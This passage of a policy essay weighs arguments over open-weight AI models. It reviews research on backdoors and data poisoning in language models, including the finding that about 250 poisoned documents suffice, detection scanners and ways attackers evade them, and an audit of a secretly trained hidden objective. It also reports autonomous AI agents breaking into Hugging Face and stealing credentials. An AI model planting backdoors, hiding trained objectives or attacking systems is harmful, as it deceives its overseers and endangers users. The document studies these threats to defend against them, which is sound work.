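The claim about many eyes therefore applies to models only in a weaker form. Extra people can help a great deal by inventing tests, since anyone can run a good test on any published model, but they add almost nothing by inspecting the weights. Repairs are harder to share than tests. Two programmers can usually correct different lines of the same program without interfering with each other, but two people who fine-tune the same model each produce a new set of weights, and combining them may undo part of either repair.

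Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restricting Chinese models in the US would stop American researchers and government evaluators from studying them, while everyone else still could. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), also thinks losing access would be a big problem for research.

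### How little data it takes to tamper with a model

Hidden behaviour is hard for outside reviewers to find. A model with a backdoor can act normally until a particular phrase or situation appears, then do something its users never asked for. A dishonest developer could install a backdoor, but so could a stranger who alters web pages that a developer later collects as training data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents to the training data. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger only made the models produce gibberish.

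With 100 documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker adds *k* documents of average length *L* to a dataset of *D* tokens, their share of the data is

*kL* / *D*.

The poisoned share of the training data shrinks as the dataset grows, but the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents. For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

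Souly and colleagues did not test models as large as today's leading ones, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is easier to plant than some subtler ones. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They could study this without training a model from scratch because they resumed the training of Pythia from a published checkpoint, much as other researchers had done with Olmo.

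Such a small number of documents is hard to spot even when the training data is published. If 250 tampered documents were hidden among the 3.2 billion in one Olmo model's training data, an auditor reading documents at random would have to get through about 8.9 million for an even chance of seeing one. An auditor who already suspects a particular phrase could search the whole collection for it in seconds with a tool like Ai2's. The data is therefore most useful when an auditor already has a clue from another source.

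### What audits can detect from the weights

Tests on the weights can provide that clue. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner that works without the training data or prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Tampered models tend to memorise the examples that planted the behaviour, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of those examples and looks for suspicious phrases. It then ranks the phrases by how they affect the model, for instance by whether they make its output unusually predictable. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't run through a company's online service.

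*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose trigger led to a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The result is good, but the sample is small. A scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms on 13 clean models. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would flag almost 30,000 clean ones. The scanner also has more trouble with triggers that produce varied responses, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

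Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a different approach. They start with a model they trust and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model never learns the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and give each prompt *x* the score

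*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*_trusted(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖,

where *h* is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes and the sum runs over the layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something its imitator didn't learn.

In one test, they trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 being a perfect score. Ranking by *s* scored 0.48, while a random order averaged 0.18. A variant that ignores the overall size of the numbers and compares only their pattern scored 0.78. They also looked for political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5, where *s* scored 0.54, the variant scored 0.30, and a random order averaged 0.16.

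These results suggest that auditors can find a hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. An AI model wrote most of the prompts without being told about any trigger, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. An auditor whose collection lacked such prompts might see nothing unusual.

Attackers can also adapt. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, report that their detector separated tampered adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy in three families of models. But they trained it on known examples of both, and a new kind of attack might look different. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that auditors can often read part of a trigger phrase from the difference between a suspect model's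 weights and those of a trusted version, but also that an attacker who knows about the test can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues' method held up better when they attacked it themselves, since their attack could hide the behaviour only by weakening it.

### What the training data adds

Weights can be enough to reveal that a model has a problem, but finding the cause usually requires the training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests methods that rank training examples by how much they contributed to a bad behaviour. The tests use planted examples because nobody has a list of the harmful documents in a real collection. If such a method works on a real model, the developer can delete the documents responsible and retrain, instead of fine-tuning the model and hoping the behaviour has gone.

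An exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025 comes closest to comparing auditors with different levels of access. Four teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had secretly trained into a model. The three teams with both the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. This supports giving auditors more than chat access, but it doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the data.

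In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) argued that people who want to check whether they can trust a model's output need the code and "the training data or information". The choice between data and information matters for hidden behaviour, because even an excellent description of billions of web pages won't mention 250 tampered ones that the developer never noticed. The FSF's stricter rule would at least give outsiders the documents to search.

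Even the FSF's rule offers little protection from a dishonest developer, who could train on extra documents and leave them out of the published dataset. To check, an outsider would have to retrain the model, but large training runs rarely produce the same weights twice, so small differences between the published and retrained models would not show that documents had been left out.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

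The best evidence for the second claim comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how autonomous AI agents broke into the company's systems through a malicious dataset and stole login credentials. Staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

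The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face says this let them finish in hours what would usually take days. It also kept the stolen credentials from passing through another company's servers. The staff needed only the weights, since the task didn't depend on how Z.ai had trained the model.

Supporters of open weights soon began citing the incident. The 37 companies that founded the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July mentioned it in their announcement, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The attack turned out to have come from two models made by OpenAI, a closed developer, while the defence used an open model. But Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The alliance's members want defenders to have both open and closed models, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

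The case shows that defenders need a capable model that will not refuse them, but not that everyone should have one. A provider could give approved security teams a version with looser safeguards. But someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, and a small hospital under attack might not be approved.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the claim more broadly. Anthropic published his reply to the letter on 27 July. In it, he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines, for comparison.

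Defenders can act on a model's output faster in computer security than in biology. A company can sometimes repair a program within hours of learning about a flaw, but vaccinating a population takes much longer, even with a model's help. Evidence from computer security therefore has little bearing on biology, and the signatories' argument about defenders is almost entirely about computer security. Amodei wants developers to settle such questions by testing each sufficiently capable model before release, whether it is open or closed.

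### Independence from a supplier

The third claim needs the fewest assumptions. OSI noted in its July statement that people with the weights can keep one version of a model and run it without an internet connection. For instance, people who had downloaded DeepSeek's V4-Pro still had it after the company retired it from its online service.

Governments can interrupt a service too. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models with an order that distinguished between people by nationality. According to The Next Web, Anthropic couldn't practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that they stayed offline for nearly three weeks. A hospital that had built its appointment system on one of them would have had to find a replacement, but it could have carried on if it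 had been running its own copy of an open-weight model.

Running a model independently still requires someone to maintain the hardware and watch for security problems, and many users will rent a large model from a hosting company instead. They can at least switch hosts and keep the same model, but they depend on the developer for improvements.

### Activists and the governments they oppose

Some people need independence from a supplier for their physical safety. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs help planning a protest before morning. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to an American company, where a government could demand them or a spy could steal them. She may also be unable to subscribe, because these services generally require a credit card from an accepted bank. A model on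 her own laptop avoids these problems, and all she needs from its developer is the weights and the code to run them.

Gladstein writes as an advocate who has trained activists with the Human Rights Foundation. He has seen activists use AI to make apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. Lee and colleagues found related problems among members of r/LocalLLaMA, who complained of a steep learning curve and thought closed systems performed better across languages, which matters to someone writing in Persian or Thai.

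A local model protects the dissident's questions, but the police can still seize her laptop. A government can also block the download site, so Gladstein's claim that nobody can stop people from downloading a model is too strong, although a friend could still bring her the file on a memory stick. Her choice of model also matters, because many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. The method that Haselhorst and colleagues used to look for political censorship could help her find out which subjects a model avoids.

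One objection is that an activist's government can download the same weights, and has more chips to run them on and many intercepted messages to analyze. Gladstein accepts that authoritarian states already use AI for surveillance and censorship, and concludes that activists can't resist them without AI of their own.

The strength of the objection depends on the government. China can train its own models, so it would lose little if American companies stopped publishing theirs. Amodei writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its army and security services. A poorer dictatorship that can't train a leading model might gain much more from free weights. It could use them to sort through a million private messages without a foreign company noticing, while the dissident uses them to write one plan. Withholding new models would deny the dictatorship and the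 dissident an improvement, but both would keep the models they already have.

### What the companies stood to gain

The July dispute began after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. On 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for evaluating models.

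The first version of the letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared two days later with 25 signatories, including Meta. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic did not sign.

| Organisation | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the campaign for the letter | Wider use of open models can sell more chips, as Shepard (2026) notes |
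| Microsoft | Signed and publicised the letter | Sells cloud computing to people who run models |
| Meta | Signed the first version | Publishes open-weight models and sets licence terms for large users |
| OpenAI | Warned of risks, then signed | Depends on closed models but also publishes gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Opposed a ban but did not sign | Sells access to closed models, which compete with free ones |
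| OSI | Opposed restrictions, then argued that weights are not enough | Gains influence if governments adopt its definition |

None of these interests makes an argument wrong, but they are a reason to check which claims have independent support. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected the accusation that Anthropic wanted to protect its business. He said that Anthropic had never called for a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals.

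He does support mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, tighter controls on chips, and action against industrial-scale distillation of competitors' models. The last of these would help Anthropic directly, since it has accused Chinese companies of copying Claude this way. Equal testing rules could also be harder for open models to satisfy, because their developers have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, which developers of closed models can control. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. But if the danger is real, the unequal effect is a reason to have the rules.

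Amodei and the signatories disagree less than the publicity suggested. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disputes their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and favours defenders.

The signatories also rely heavily on the history of open-source software, whose transparency came from published source code. They ask governments to invest in shared datasets and tools, but they don't ask developers to publish the data behind their own models. OSI welcomed the attention to open weights in September and then pressed this point.

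### Whether openness spreads power

Lastly, the signatories claim that open weights keep a few companies from controlling AI. Open weights create competition among hosting companies, because any company with suitable chips and permission under the licence can sell access to the same model. But a large company can also use a release to hold competitors back. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. In an e-mail to the board, reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

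David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made a broader criticism in their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, even the most open releases fail to democratise research and development, which still require computing power on the scale of a data centre. Publishing the training data does not solve this problem. Ai2 has released nearly everything a company would need to retrain Olmo 3, but few people have 1,024 suitable chips.

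The criticism applies best to training leading models. People can fine-tune a model for much less, and the developers of Puro-2B trained a small one from scratch for about $5,000. The criticism also doesn't show that closed models would spread power better, since their developers keep the weights as well as the chips. But it does explain why Nvidia can support openness without giving up much. According to Gladstein, Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has also acquired Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights.

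Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, asks whom openness is supposed to free. He argues that free software aimed to free computer users, but the open source movement that grew out of it freed developers instead. He attributes this to changes in the world around the movement rather than to a betrayal. He expects a similar problem with AI, since researchers and developers who all want open weights have different goals that they will have to reconcile.

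Stallman would answer that users who can't program still benefit from changes made by people who can. They benefit only if the changes reach them. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes DeepSeek's model and offers patients a chatbot on its website. The hospital no longer depends on OpenAI or Anthropic, but its patients have no more control over the modified model than they would have over ChatGPT, because they have no copy of it and the MIT licence doesn't oblige the hospital to give them one.
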